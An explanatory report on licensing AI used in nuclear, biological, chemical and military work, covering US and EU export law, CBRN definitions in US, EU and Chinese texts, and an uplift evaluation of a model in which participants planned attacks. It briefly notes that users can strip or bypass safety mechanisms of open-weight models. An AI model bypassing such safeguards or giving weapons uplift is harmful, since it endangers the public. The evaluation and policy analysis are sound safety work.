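# Export-style controls on AI applications in nuclear, biological, chemical and military fields

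## How export controls work and what a separate regime for AI applications would add

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before someone sends certain goods, software or knowledge to another country. Most export controls relevant to AI cover dual-use items, which SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, defines as goods, software and technology with potential uses in both civilian and military products. A gravity meter is a typical example, since geologists use it to look for ore and missile engineers use gravity measurements to correct a flight path. Governments review certain sales of dual-use items in advance and refuse those whose buyer or purpose worries them, but they rarely ban the trade altogether.

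Governments and scholars have proposed a separate licensing system, modeled on export controls, for AI used in nuclear, biological, chemical and military work. A company would need permission to supply an AI system built or used for such work, and in some versions to develop one, while software for accounting or translation would not need a license. Such a rule is an application control, meaning it applies because of what an AI system is built or used for, regardless of the system's size or the chips it runs on. How much it would add depends on how much the existing rules already cover.

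### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main US rules for dual-use items, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so emailing a file abroad counts. Under the EU's *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), transmitting software or technology by email, telephone or other electronic means also counts as an export. In a recital, the EU called for general licences or common interpretations for transfers to a cloud, to reduce paperwork for exporters and officials.

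US law also treats some transfers inside the country as exports. A Californian company that shows controlled source code to a visiting engineer from India counts as having exported it to India. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and even a conversation can be one. The rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that machines run. AI models fit this division badly. People don't write or read a model's weights, the numbers set in training, but anyone who has the file can alter the model as well as run it.

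In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied the foreign-person idea to whole models. It directed the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

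Sending or storing unclassified technology under end-to-end encryption is not an export, provided that the encryption meets the required standard and the sender does not deliberately store the data in a country under a US arms embargo. If the sender hands over the password knowing that it will give access to someone who needs a licence, this requires the same permission as handing over the data. More important for AI, the EAR do not apply to most published software and information, or to the results of fundamental research. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, is exempt from the ordinary licence rules to the extent that its weights count as published.

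### How a licence decision runs

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* reduces the decision to five factual questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else the recipient does. Suppose a US company wants to sell a foreign manufacturer a machine-learning program that designs valves for chemical plants.

The company first checks whether the EAR apply to the program. They do not apply if another agency exclusively controls the item: the State Department for munitions, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for certain reactor equipment, and the Department of Energy for technology used to produce special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium). If the EAR do apply, the company looks for an entry on the Commerce Control List that describes the program. Each entry has a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN),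 and anything that no entry describes is classified as EAR99. The company may ask BIS for a ruling, but it is responsible for its own mistakes.

If an item is listed, the company next checks the destination. The item's entry gives one or more reasons for control, and the company looks these up on a chart against the buyer's country. Gravity meters (ECCN 6A007), for example, are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. If the chart has a mark for any of an item's reasons in the buyer's country, the sale needs a licence. The company doesn't use the chart for a program classified as EAR99, because such a program is not a listed item.

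Whatever the item, the company has to check whether BIS has barred or restricted the recipient and whether the intended use is prohibited. Financing or freight forwarding in support of a weapons project can also be reason enough to avoid a customer. If the sale needs a licence, the company looks for a licence exception and applies for a licence if it finds none. Exceptions are generally not available when the licence is required because of the end user or end use.

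These steps rest on two kinds of rule. A list-based control applies to any item that matches a published description. An end-use control, or catch-all, applies to a transaction because of what the recipient will do, whether or not the item is on a list. If the valve program is EAR99, the company can export it to most countries without a licence, but it needs one if it learns that the buyer makes nerve agents. Exporters usually know their product well enough to check it against a list, but they may not know enough about their customer to apply a catch-all. BIS can fill that gap by notifying an individual company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a specific export now needs a licence.

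### The supplier regimes and the treaties behind them

National control lists largely follow lists that supplier countries negotiate in four informal groups, none of which is based on a treaty. Members agree on entries by consensus and then write them into their own law.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, lists reactors, enrichment and reprocessing equipment, and related dual-use goods. It builds on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, whose parties may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards cover the material. The Australia Group formed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. It lists precursor chemicals, pathogens, toxins and production equipment, and it supports the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention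 of 1993.

The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) covers rockets and drones that can deliver weapons of mass destruction, along with their parts. The Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods, including most of the entries on electronics and computers. Neither is based on its own treaty. The EU's *List of Dual-Use Items* implements the controls of all four groups and of the Chemical Weapons Convention in a single document. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* amended the list in September 2025.

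UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every member state, including those outside the four groups, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors and to maintain export controls on related materials. The resolution defines those materials partly by reference to national control lists, so a state that lists an AI tool for weapons design must control its export under the resolution.

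Some writers want to build on this system for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the four groups as analogies and describes the US chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime for advanced chips. But the groups have struggled to control new technology. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls* (Viski, Jones and colleagues, 2020), Wassenaar members agreed in 2013 to control intrusion software, the tools used to break into computers. Industry opposition forced the United States to withdraw its version, and the members settled on a narrower text in 2017. Attempts to list 3D-printing equipment failed in the missile regime in 2014 and in the nuclear one in 2016.

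### Where in the making of an AI system a control can attach

Lawmakers can intervene at six points: the chips, the training data, the weights, remote access to chips or models, the finished application, and the output.

Export law suits chips well because they are the part of AI that still crosses borders as physical goods. The October 2022 controls define an advanced chip by its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips, both of which can be measured. Training data is harder to control. Controlled technical drawings remain controlled when someone feeds them to a model, but Viski and colleagues note that large datasets are already freely available online. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a separate list entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The government announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced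 Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rescission also removed the entry for weights.

Congress did not write the existing export control statutes with remote access in mind. A customer who rents chips in a foreign data centre never receives them, and cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argued for new legislation on the ground that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 does not explicitly address remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and it was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields'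 *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

The November rule from BIS requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The licence is still for the chip, but it is required because of how the chip will be used remotely.

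US law has at least one precedent for controlling a finished AI application, the point of control that matters most here. In January 2020 BIS imposed a licence requirement on software specially designed to train neural networks to analyse geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures. The entry named a task and set no threshold of computing power. Naming a task narrows a control only to the extent that the software is specific to that task. Uber complained during the public comments that the entry's terms were vague enough to catch other software, and Viski and colleagues point out that the same kind of program is useful in medical imaging and gaming.

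Existing export controls can already cover AI output, which reduces the need for new law. The EAR control technology by its content, so an AI-generated design for a listed component can be controlled technology just as an engineer's drawing can. The practical difficulty is that an exporter has to recognise what the model has produced before the output leaves the country.

### The arguments for and against a separate track

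Supporters of an application control argue that a general rule that uses size as a stand-in for danger misses small systems that do harm and burdens large ones that do none. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) makes this case against the computing thresholds in US policy, such as the line of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a 2023 executive order. It reports two cases that no plausible computing threshold would catch. The first is Ukrainian forces' use of models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly fourteen times less powerful than an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. The second is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers.

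These examples are strong evidence for the military field, where recognising objects in pictures is itself a military capability. They provide little evidence about whether a small model can do comparable harm in nuclear or chemical work, which also needs materials and equipment.

Another argument for controlling AI applications is that it would restore the older method of export control, in which officials began with a weapon and worked backwards to the goods needed to make it. Since 2018 the United States has tried instead to start with a promising technology and work forward to its possible dangers, and Viski and colleagues blame this for much of the vagueness in its attempts to control AI. They add that application-specific software is about as hard to control as general software, but may be easier to track because it is tied to a definite outcome.

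However, such a track needs a definition of what it licenses, and the one Gupta and Reddie offer is very broad. They would count as weaponised any system with the capability to cause harm or "to create an asymmetric advantage in conflict", or to materially facilitate such effects. Read literally, that includes a good logistics program, so a licensing track that used this definition would bring back the overreach it was meant to fix.

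Opponents answer that existing law already covers these uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made this argument in an analysis that used ChatGPT and GPT-4 as examples. It said that for more than thirty years, end-use controls have prohibited anyone from exporting US-origin software, which includes AI models, without a licence if they know it will support a missile or a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Separate rules on the conduct of US persons apply even when the model is foreign or free to download. On this view, a new regime would duplicate the existing one and make American companies lose business.

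That answer is persuasive for exporters who know, or deliberately avoid knowing, what a customer is doing. But CSET concedes that the rules do not cover people who build or supply AI without knowledge of any weapons use and without a warning from BIS. They also do not cover foreigners abroad working with items outside US jurisdiction, or activity wholly inside the United States that involves no foreign person. Viski and colleagues add that catch-alls are hard to prosecute and leave honest exporters uncertain, and that both problems are worse with AI because its end uses are so unsettled.

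A separate track could help mostly by filling those gaps. It would attach the licence to the application, so the government would not have to prove what the seller knew about the buyer. It could also cover domestic development and use, though it would then be export control in style only and would need its own statutory basis. A national law could do little about foreign developers who use no American inputs. Controlling them would require agreement among the supplier states, whose experience with intrusion software is not encouraging.

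### AI that helps make a weapon and AI that runs inside one

Proposals often use a phrase like "AI in the nuclear field" for two different things. One is AI that helps someone build a weapon. Viski and colleagues give the example of generative design, in which a program improves the shape of a part by repeated trial and might let a user without advanced training 3D-print weapon components. The other is AI that operates inside a weapon system or a plant. Their example is software that supports early warning or command and control for nuclear forces, where people may come to trust its output over their own judgement.

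Export licensing suits the design tool fairly well, because the aim is to keep a capability from people who lack it. The licensing officer can ask who wants the tool and what they could make with it. Licensing does much less to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. A state that uses AI this way already has the weapons and probably builds the software itself, so there may be no export to license. The danger is a false alarm or misplaced trust in the software, and the remedies are testing and rules about human control.

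Civil plants fall in between, because software that runs a power reactor's cooling system is mainly a matter for the domestic safety regulator, while selling control software to a foreign enrichment plant is also a proliferation question. In biology, the same split separates a model that designs organisms from one that runs an automated laboratory. The split is less clear in the military field, where a company can export a targeting program as a product and the buyer can install it directly in a weapon.

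## How the four fields are defined

Proposals for application controls usually list nuclear, biological, chemical and military AI. Existing laws and frameworks on dangerous AI mostly list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons instead. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material to contaminate people or places, without a nuclear explosion. Anyone drafting a licensing rule for "nuclear" AI therefore has to decide whether the rule extends to radioactive material from a hospital. If they borrow the CBRN wording, they have to define the military field separately.

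The definitions in the best-known American, European and Chinese texts determine which companies must report to a government or publish a safety plan, or only organise a list of risks. None of these texts requires a licence. Vague wording does limited harm in them, because a company that is unsure can file a report and carry on. A licensing rule holds up a sale until an official approves it, so the company has to know beforehand whether the rule applies.

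### Five ways of drawing the boundary

The oldest way to define a field is to list its agents, materials and equipment. A customs officer can check a shipment against the Australia Group's lists without guessing at anyone's intentions. AI is harder to cover because a model isn't a pathogen or a precursor. A list can cover a model only indirectly, such as through a design for a listed component or software that a company specially designed for listed equipment. Lists also cover only what their drafters knew about, so a new toxic molecule that a model generates probably won't be listed.

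A definition by end use covers a new molecule if someone intends to use it as a weapon. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. US rules on military end use apply similar reasoning to the military field. This method fails when a customer hides the purpose. It also does little about a model that anyone can download, since the developer has no customer to ask about its use.

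Capability definitions classify a system by what it lets people do, regardless of intentions. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much the system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available tools. This approach can cover a general chatbot that nobody built for weapons work. But someone has to measure the uplift, preferably before release, and the result depends on which tools the system is compared with. As public tools improve, the same model provides less uplift, so a product could drop out of a controlled category without changing.

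Training data is easier to check, since developers know what they trained on. A regulator could, for example, restrict models trained mainly on DNA sequences or weapons research. Such a rule would also cover models for breeding crops or designing vaccines. It would miss a model that gets its knowledge later, through further training or by looking up documents while answering. A developer could also avoid the rule by adding other data until the sensitive data no longer made up most of the total.

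The remaining method defines a field by the customer or institution. It suits the military field best, because an army can often use image recognition or logistics software without modification. A government could require a licence for any AI sold to a foreign army or weapons laboratory. That rule would also cover a program that schedules appointments at the army's hospital, but it would miss a lone attacker or a front company the government had not identified.

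Computing power is a popular alternative to all of these, but it doesn't define a field. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators keep returning to it because the many uses of a general-purpose model, from writing children's stories to drafting contracts, share only technical properties such as size and computing use. These are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. The paper recommends regulating uses and impacts. That supports application controls in general, but a government would rather not wait until AI is used for weapons before regulating it. As a compromise, most of the actual texts combine a dangerous capability with a numerical threshold.

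### The wordings side by side

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the pattern when it defined a "dual-use foundation model" by what it could help people do and required developers of the largest models to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027. Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act.

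The Chinese wording comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the country's internet regulator. TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* in 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025) analyse version 2.0 in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The current version is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

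| Text | Weapons named | What the AI does | Numerical line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Tens of billions of parameters; interim reporting at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| California, SB 53 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |
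| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Causes or materially enables harm through "the creation or use" of a weapon | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage |
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or raising the impact they achieve | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, where the AI Act presumes systemic risk |
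| China, version 1.0 (TC260) | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles | "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" | None given for weapons |
| China, version 2.0 (quoted by Sheehan and Singer) | Nuclear, biological, chemical, missiles | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons | Grades based on intelligence, type of application and scale |

The American order contained two tests that didn't match. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model covered only models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns). But until the Commerce Department wrote detailed criteria, developers had to report any model above the computing thresholds in the table. A specialised protein model could exceed the lower threshold without meeting the definition. That threshold, for biological models, was a thousand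 times lower than the general one because these models are much smaller than chatbots. The order set no separate threshold for models trained on chemical or nuclear data.

California's test covers the quality of the help and excludes information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. The executive order focused on how far the model lowered the barrier for non-experts. These standards differ because a model can answer like an experienced chemist without lowering the barrier if a textbook gives the same answers.

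The EU wording is the broadest of the Western ones. It includes accidents as well as attacks, and materials as well as weapons. It also covers an increase in impact, so it can apply to a model that helps a skilled scientist cause greater harm. The capability test in the American order covered only help to non-experts.

China's first version appears to draw on the American order. Both texts cover non-experts who "design, synthesize, acquire" and use weapons, and both cover automated discovery of software vulnerabilities across "a wide range of potential targets". The main difference is that China's version replaces radiological weapons with missiles. TC260 also went well beyond defining capabilities. It said developers should keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training sets, improve their ability to trace the end use of their systems, and comply with export controls when they supply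 models abroad. The same document lists other countries' export restrictions as a risk to China's supply chain.

Version 2.0 focuses more on knowledge that models have already absorbed. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes its explanation that training data may include the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems can look up more. According to the explanation, extremists could use such systems to design and make weapons, "undermining existing control regimes". Missiles are in the risk's name, though the quoted explanation does not mention them. Version 2.0 also introduced the grading system, which Sheehan and Singer describe as high-level and a bit bureaucratic. TC260 kept the three grading factors in version 3.0.

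None of the three versions is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the original a governance "toolbox" that laid the groundwork for more detailed rules. The law professor Wen Yuheng described version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow, in a China Central Television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The frameworks still matter because work on formal standards followed the first two versions. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after version 1.0, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

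### The disputed edges

Radiological material is the clearest case of an omission that could matter. The Chinese texts name nuclear weapons, which release energy by splitting or fusing atoms, and a device that only scatters radioactive material does neither. Sheehan and Singer nonetheless summarise version 2.0 as covering "CBRN", a natural shorthand that adds radiological weapons to the quoted wording. A regulator could read "nuclear" broadly enough to include them, but an exporter facing a penalty would want the law to say so explicitly.

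The Western AI texts leave out missiles, although export controls already treat them as part of the same problem. These texts use the CBRN formula, which covers what harms people but not how it is delivered. Guidance software for a long-range drone would fit the Chinese wording but none of the four Western ones. A licensing regime with a military field would probably cover it under that field, but the drafters would have to decide whether civilian drone software counts as military.

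Cyber operations fall outside the four fields, but nearly every text mentions them alongside those fields. The executive order and the EU code treat them as a separate danger. California covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. China's version 1.0 mentions cyber weapons in the same sentence as nuclear weapons, under the misuse of dual-use items. In version 3.0, TC260 lists cybersecurity threats under their own heading and warns that attackers could use AI to build and spread autonomous cyber weapons.

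There is a good argument for keeping cyber separate. A would-be nuclear or chemical attacker who has the knowledge still needs materials and equipment, which existing controls can restrict, while a hacker with a capable model needs little else. Defenders also need the same model to find the same flaws. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities. A CBRN definition wouldn't have covered that concern.

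Defensive research is harder to classify because the weapons treaties permit it. A laboratory that develops vaccines or gas masks has to understand the threat, and may want the same model that a regulator most wants to restrict. An end-use definition would allow the laboratory to use it, but a capability definition would not unless it included an exemption. Existing exemptions differ. California exempts lawful activity by the federal government, which helps an army laboratory but not a university. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and separately those developed and used solely for scientific research. A licensing regime that copied the military exclusion would leave out the military field.

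Toxic industrial chemicals are compounds that factories make and ship in large quantities for ordinary purposes but can kill people if released deliberately. Many are not on control lists because licensing them would burden much of the chemical industry. They still count as chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention if someone intends to use them as weapons. An AI rule that refers to a list of agents is therefore narrower than one that refers to "chemical weapons", even if both say they cover the chemical field.

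### Turning a capability definition into a test

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) show in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* how much a tester has to decide before "uplift" has a clear meaning. The team, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, tested an unreleased general-purpose model in all four CBRN fields. They counted deliberate releases of toxic industrial chemicals as chemical attacks and treated radiological devices as a separate field.

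More than 500 non-experts with a little relevant education took part. The chemistry participants, for example, had passed at least one college-level chemistry course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject. The researchers gave each person a fictional attacker, a weapon, a target and a budget, and asked only for a written plan. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain nuclear material and get it across a border, so it didn't test whether the model helps anyone build a bomb.

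One group planned with the model from the start. Another had only the internet and a search engine. A crossover group planned without the model on one day and revised its plans with the model on a second day. The groups were compared to see whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve a plan they already had. Technical and operational experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. They rated each stage for accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success.

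The researchers counted uplift as material only if the improvement on a measure was statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for the number of comparisons, and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range. That means one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on an estimated probability. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones.

Three further criteria applied to the plans made with the model. Experts had to rate the model's instruction as equivalent to an expert's in at least 10% of cases. At least 70% of cases had to include practical technical instruction, and in all four fields at least 96% did. The estimated chances of delivering the weapon and causing mass casualties had to exceed limits that the researchers derived from historical attempts.

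| Field | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (below limit) | 11% (above limit) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (below limit) | 2.6% (below limit) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (above limit) | 21% (above limit) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (below limit) | Not assessed |

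Only the radiological field passed every criterion. China's wording omits this field, and that gap looks more serious because it is the one field in which this model provided material uplift. This is a single result from one model, and others may differ.

The results also show how much the legal wording matters. All four fields passed the test for expert-level instruction, which is close to California's phrase about expert-level assistance. Only one passed the test for material uplift, which is closer to the executive order's language about lowering barriers. The two tests diverge most in the chemical field, where experts rated the instruction highly in 69% of cases but the plans weren't materially better than those of people with a search engine. California's exception for publicly accessible information might bring the tests closer, though a court would have to decide how.

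The threshold is strict because a model must pass on both new and revised plans. In at least one field, Gupta and colleagues found significant effects in opposite directions for the two kinds of plan. A model that greatly helped beginners but made existing plans worse wouldn't count as providing material uplift. The researchers chose the 10% and 70% cut-offs for instruction after discussion with experts, so a regulator could reasonably choose others. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have government agencies set hazard levels instead of leaving them to companies.

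After the test, the developers trained the model to resist the radiological misuse they had found and updated its content filters. When they tested it again, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. It could still have met the executive order's definition, which applied even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse. For export control, the order's approach seems right whenever the weights leave the country, because users of open-source models may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms, as TC260 notes in version 3.0. The second test is more informative when customers can reach the model only through the developer's servers.

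Earlier evidence on uplift is thin. In a study described by Gupta and colleagues, RAND, a US research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, meaning a gap at least that large would be common even if the model made no difference). With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and it used models from summer 2023. The Amazon study is much larger, but its experts also judged written plans, which don't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

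The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by independent experts from many countries, reflects this uncertainty. Herzog and colleagues cite its finding that several leading developers added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. This is weaker than showing that the models do help. It may be enough for a company deciding whether to add a filter, but a licensing agency that used the same standard would in effect require a license for any model that nobody had tested well. The report's 2025 edition called the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments can act on weak evidence and get it wrong, or wait for better evidence and act too late.

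### One toxicity model under each definition

Suppose a company sells a small model, trained on published laboratory measurements, that uses a chemical's structure to estimate how poisonous it is. Drug makers would buy it to discard dangerous compounds early, but someone looking for a poison could also use its scores. The model gives no instructions for making anything.

A list of agents and precursors doesn't cover this model, because it isn't a chemical. Under an end-use definition, a drug company can buy the model freely, but a buyer known to be making nerve agents needs a licence. A definition based on the customer would control sales to a military chemical laboratory, even if its staff only wanted the model for work on antidotes.

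The Western capability definitions all exclude the model, whatever its weapons risk. It is too small and specialised to be a dual-use foundation model under the executive order or a frontier model in California or New York, and the EU code applies only to general-purpose models. China's version 1.0 sets no minimum size for the weapons risk, so the model would fit its wording if it greatly reduced what a non-expert needs to design a chemical weapon. It probably doesn't, since free programs that predict toxicity already exist and a non-expert would still have to make the substance.

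Testing wouldn't settle this easily. Wang and colleagues point out that an evaluator can measure a specialised model's performance clearly by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. But the drug company is paying for that accuracy, and measuring it doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker. The Amazon procedure wouldn't show this either. Its participants received the weapon agent as part of the scenario and planned only the later steps, whereas a toxicity model would help mainly with choosing the agent. They were also near-beginners, and a trained chemist might benefit much more from such a tool.

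If a field is defined by training data, the models it covers depend on how the drafters describe that data. The executive order's lower computing threshold applied to models trained on biological sequences, so a model trained on chemical measurements fell outside it. The Chinese frameworks call for developers to exclude sensitive data on chemical weapons from training. Measurements for known nerve agents might well count as sensitive, but a model trained without them could be worse at recognising a dangerous compound that resembles one, and so less useful to the drug company as a safety tool.

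To be certain of covering the model, drafters could write a list entry for software specially designed to predict toxicity, much as the United States did in 2020 for software that analyses geospatial imagery. The entry would be clear enough for exporters to apply, but it would also cover every ordinary sale to a foreign drug company unless the drafters exempted certain customers or end uses.

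## End-use rules that already reach AI in weapons work

Part 744 of the EAR contains the American end-use rules, which already require a licence to sell the toxicity model to a foreign buyer known to be making nerve agents. Six of its sections matter most for AI in weapons work.

| Section | Use or user that triggers a licence | What it covers | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744.2, nuclear | Nuclear explosives; reactors and certain other plants outside international safeguards; enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and plutonium fuel, even under safeguards | Any item subject to the EAR | Everywhere except a list of exempt countries |
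| 744.3, missiles | Rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km; those of any range that deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Any item subject to the EAR | Country Group D:4 for range; nearly worldwide for delivery of such weapons |
| 744.4, chemical and biological | Chemical or biological weapons, from design to stockpiling; whole plants for certain precursors | Any item subject to the EAR | Worldwide for weapons; outside the Australia Group for plants |
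| 744.6, US persons | Nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, precursor plants, or military intelligence | Services, and items not subject to the EAR | Varies by use; worldwide for chemical and biological weapons |
| 744.21, military | Military equipment, armed forces, national police, and those who support military end uses | Certain listed items, or any item for Russia and Belarus | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Russia and Belarus |
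| 744.22, military intelligence | Intelligence and reconnaissance units of armed forces, and equipment that supports them | Any item subject to the EAR | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and others such as Iran and North Korea |

Under BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, the toxicity model would need a licence even if the weapons maker were in an allied country. BIS would refuse the licence if the model made a material contribution to the weapon. The nuclear section exempts some countries but covers more than bombs. *Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a licence for a program that improves an enrichment plant in a non-exempt country, even if the plant is under international safeguards.

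The missile section, eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, has an unusual provision for exporters who lack information. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its product will go into a rocket or drone in a Group D:4 country (a group chosen for missile concerns) but can't determine the craft's range or whether it will deliver one of these weapons. A company selling navigation software to a drone maker there can't avoid the rule by saying it doesn't know what the drone is for.

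The nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological sections apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers an item. A company that answers foreign customers' questions with a model on its own servers may not be exporting the model, because the customers never receive it. The section on US persons can still apply, since it covers services. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires them to have a licence for any contract or service that they know "may assist or benefit" one of the weapons uses. That is a lower bar than knowing that an item "will be used" in a weapon.

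The military section controls much less software. For China and four other countries, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers only items on a special list, which excludes EAR99 software. An American company could sell the Chinese army an EAR99 program for planning truck routes without a licence under this section, unless BIS had told it to apply for one. Selling the same program to the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department would require a licence under BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial.

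### What an exporter has to know

Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts they knew or deliberately avoided learning the facts. According to NYU's compliance blog, this wording dates to 1996, and US anti-bribery law has used the same concept since 1988, including for bribes that companies pay through agents.

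In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have focused more directly on what a sensible exporter should have realised. The current definition doesn't contain it. A standard based on what AI providers should have noticed would put more pressure on them to look.

In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS explains how to apply the definition. Exporters look for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper use, user or destination. Examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a customer who is reluctant to discuss what a product is for. If the information an exporter receives contains no red flags, the exporter can rely on what the customer has told it and generally has no duty to investigate.

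A red flag obliges the firm to inquire. If it still has concerns afterwards, it should refrain from the transaction or submit the facts to BIS and wait. It also must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning the end use. An employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, so the firm can be liable even if a warning never leaves the sales department.

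In one red flag that concerned AI directly, BIS told providers of computing services to ask whether a customer headquartered outside a group of favoured countries intended to export a model they were helping it train. But the red flag applied only to models whose weights fell under ECCN 4E091, the entry that BIS removed in November 2026.

BIS has recently relied more on the lower standard of knowledge. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, describes a $140 million resolution in July 2025 with an exporter of chip-design software over sales to China. The BIS part of the settlement was based on what the exporter had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, and not just on what it actually knew. The case shows that software companies can face heavy penalties under this standard. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a seller of chip-design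 software usually deals with identifiable business customers over a long period.

### How an is-informed letter works

BIS can send an is-informed letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be used in, or diverted to, one of the activities in part 744. The test for US persons is even looser, because BIS only has to find that an activity "could involve" support for a prohibited use.

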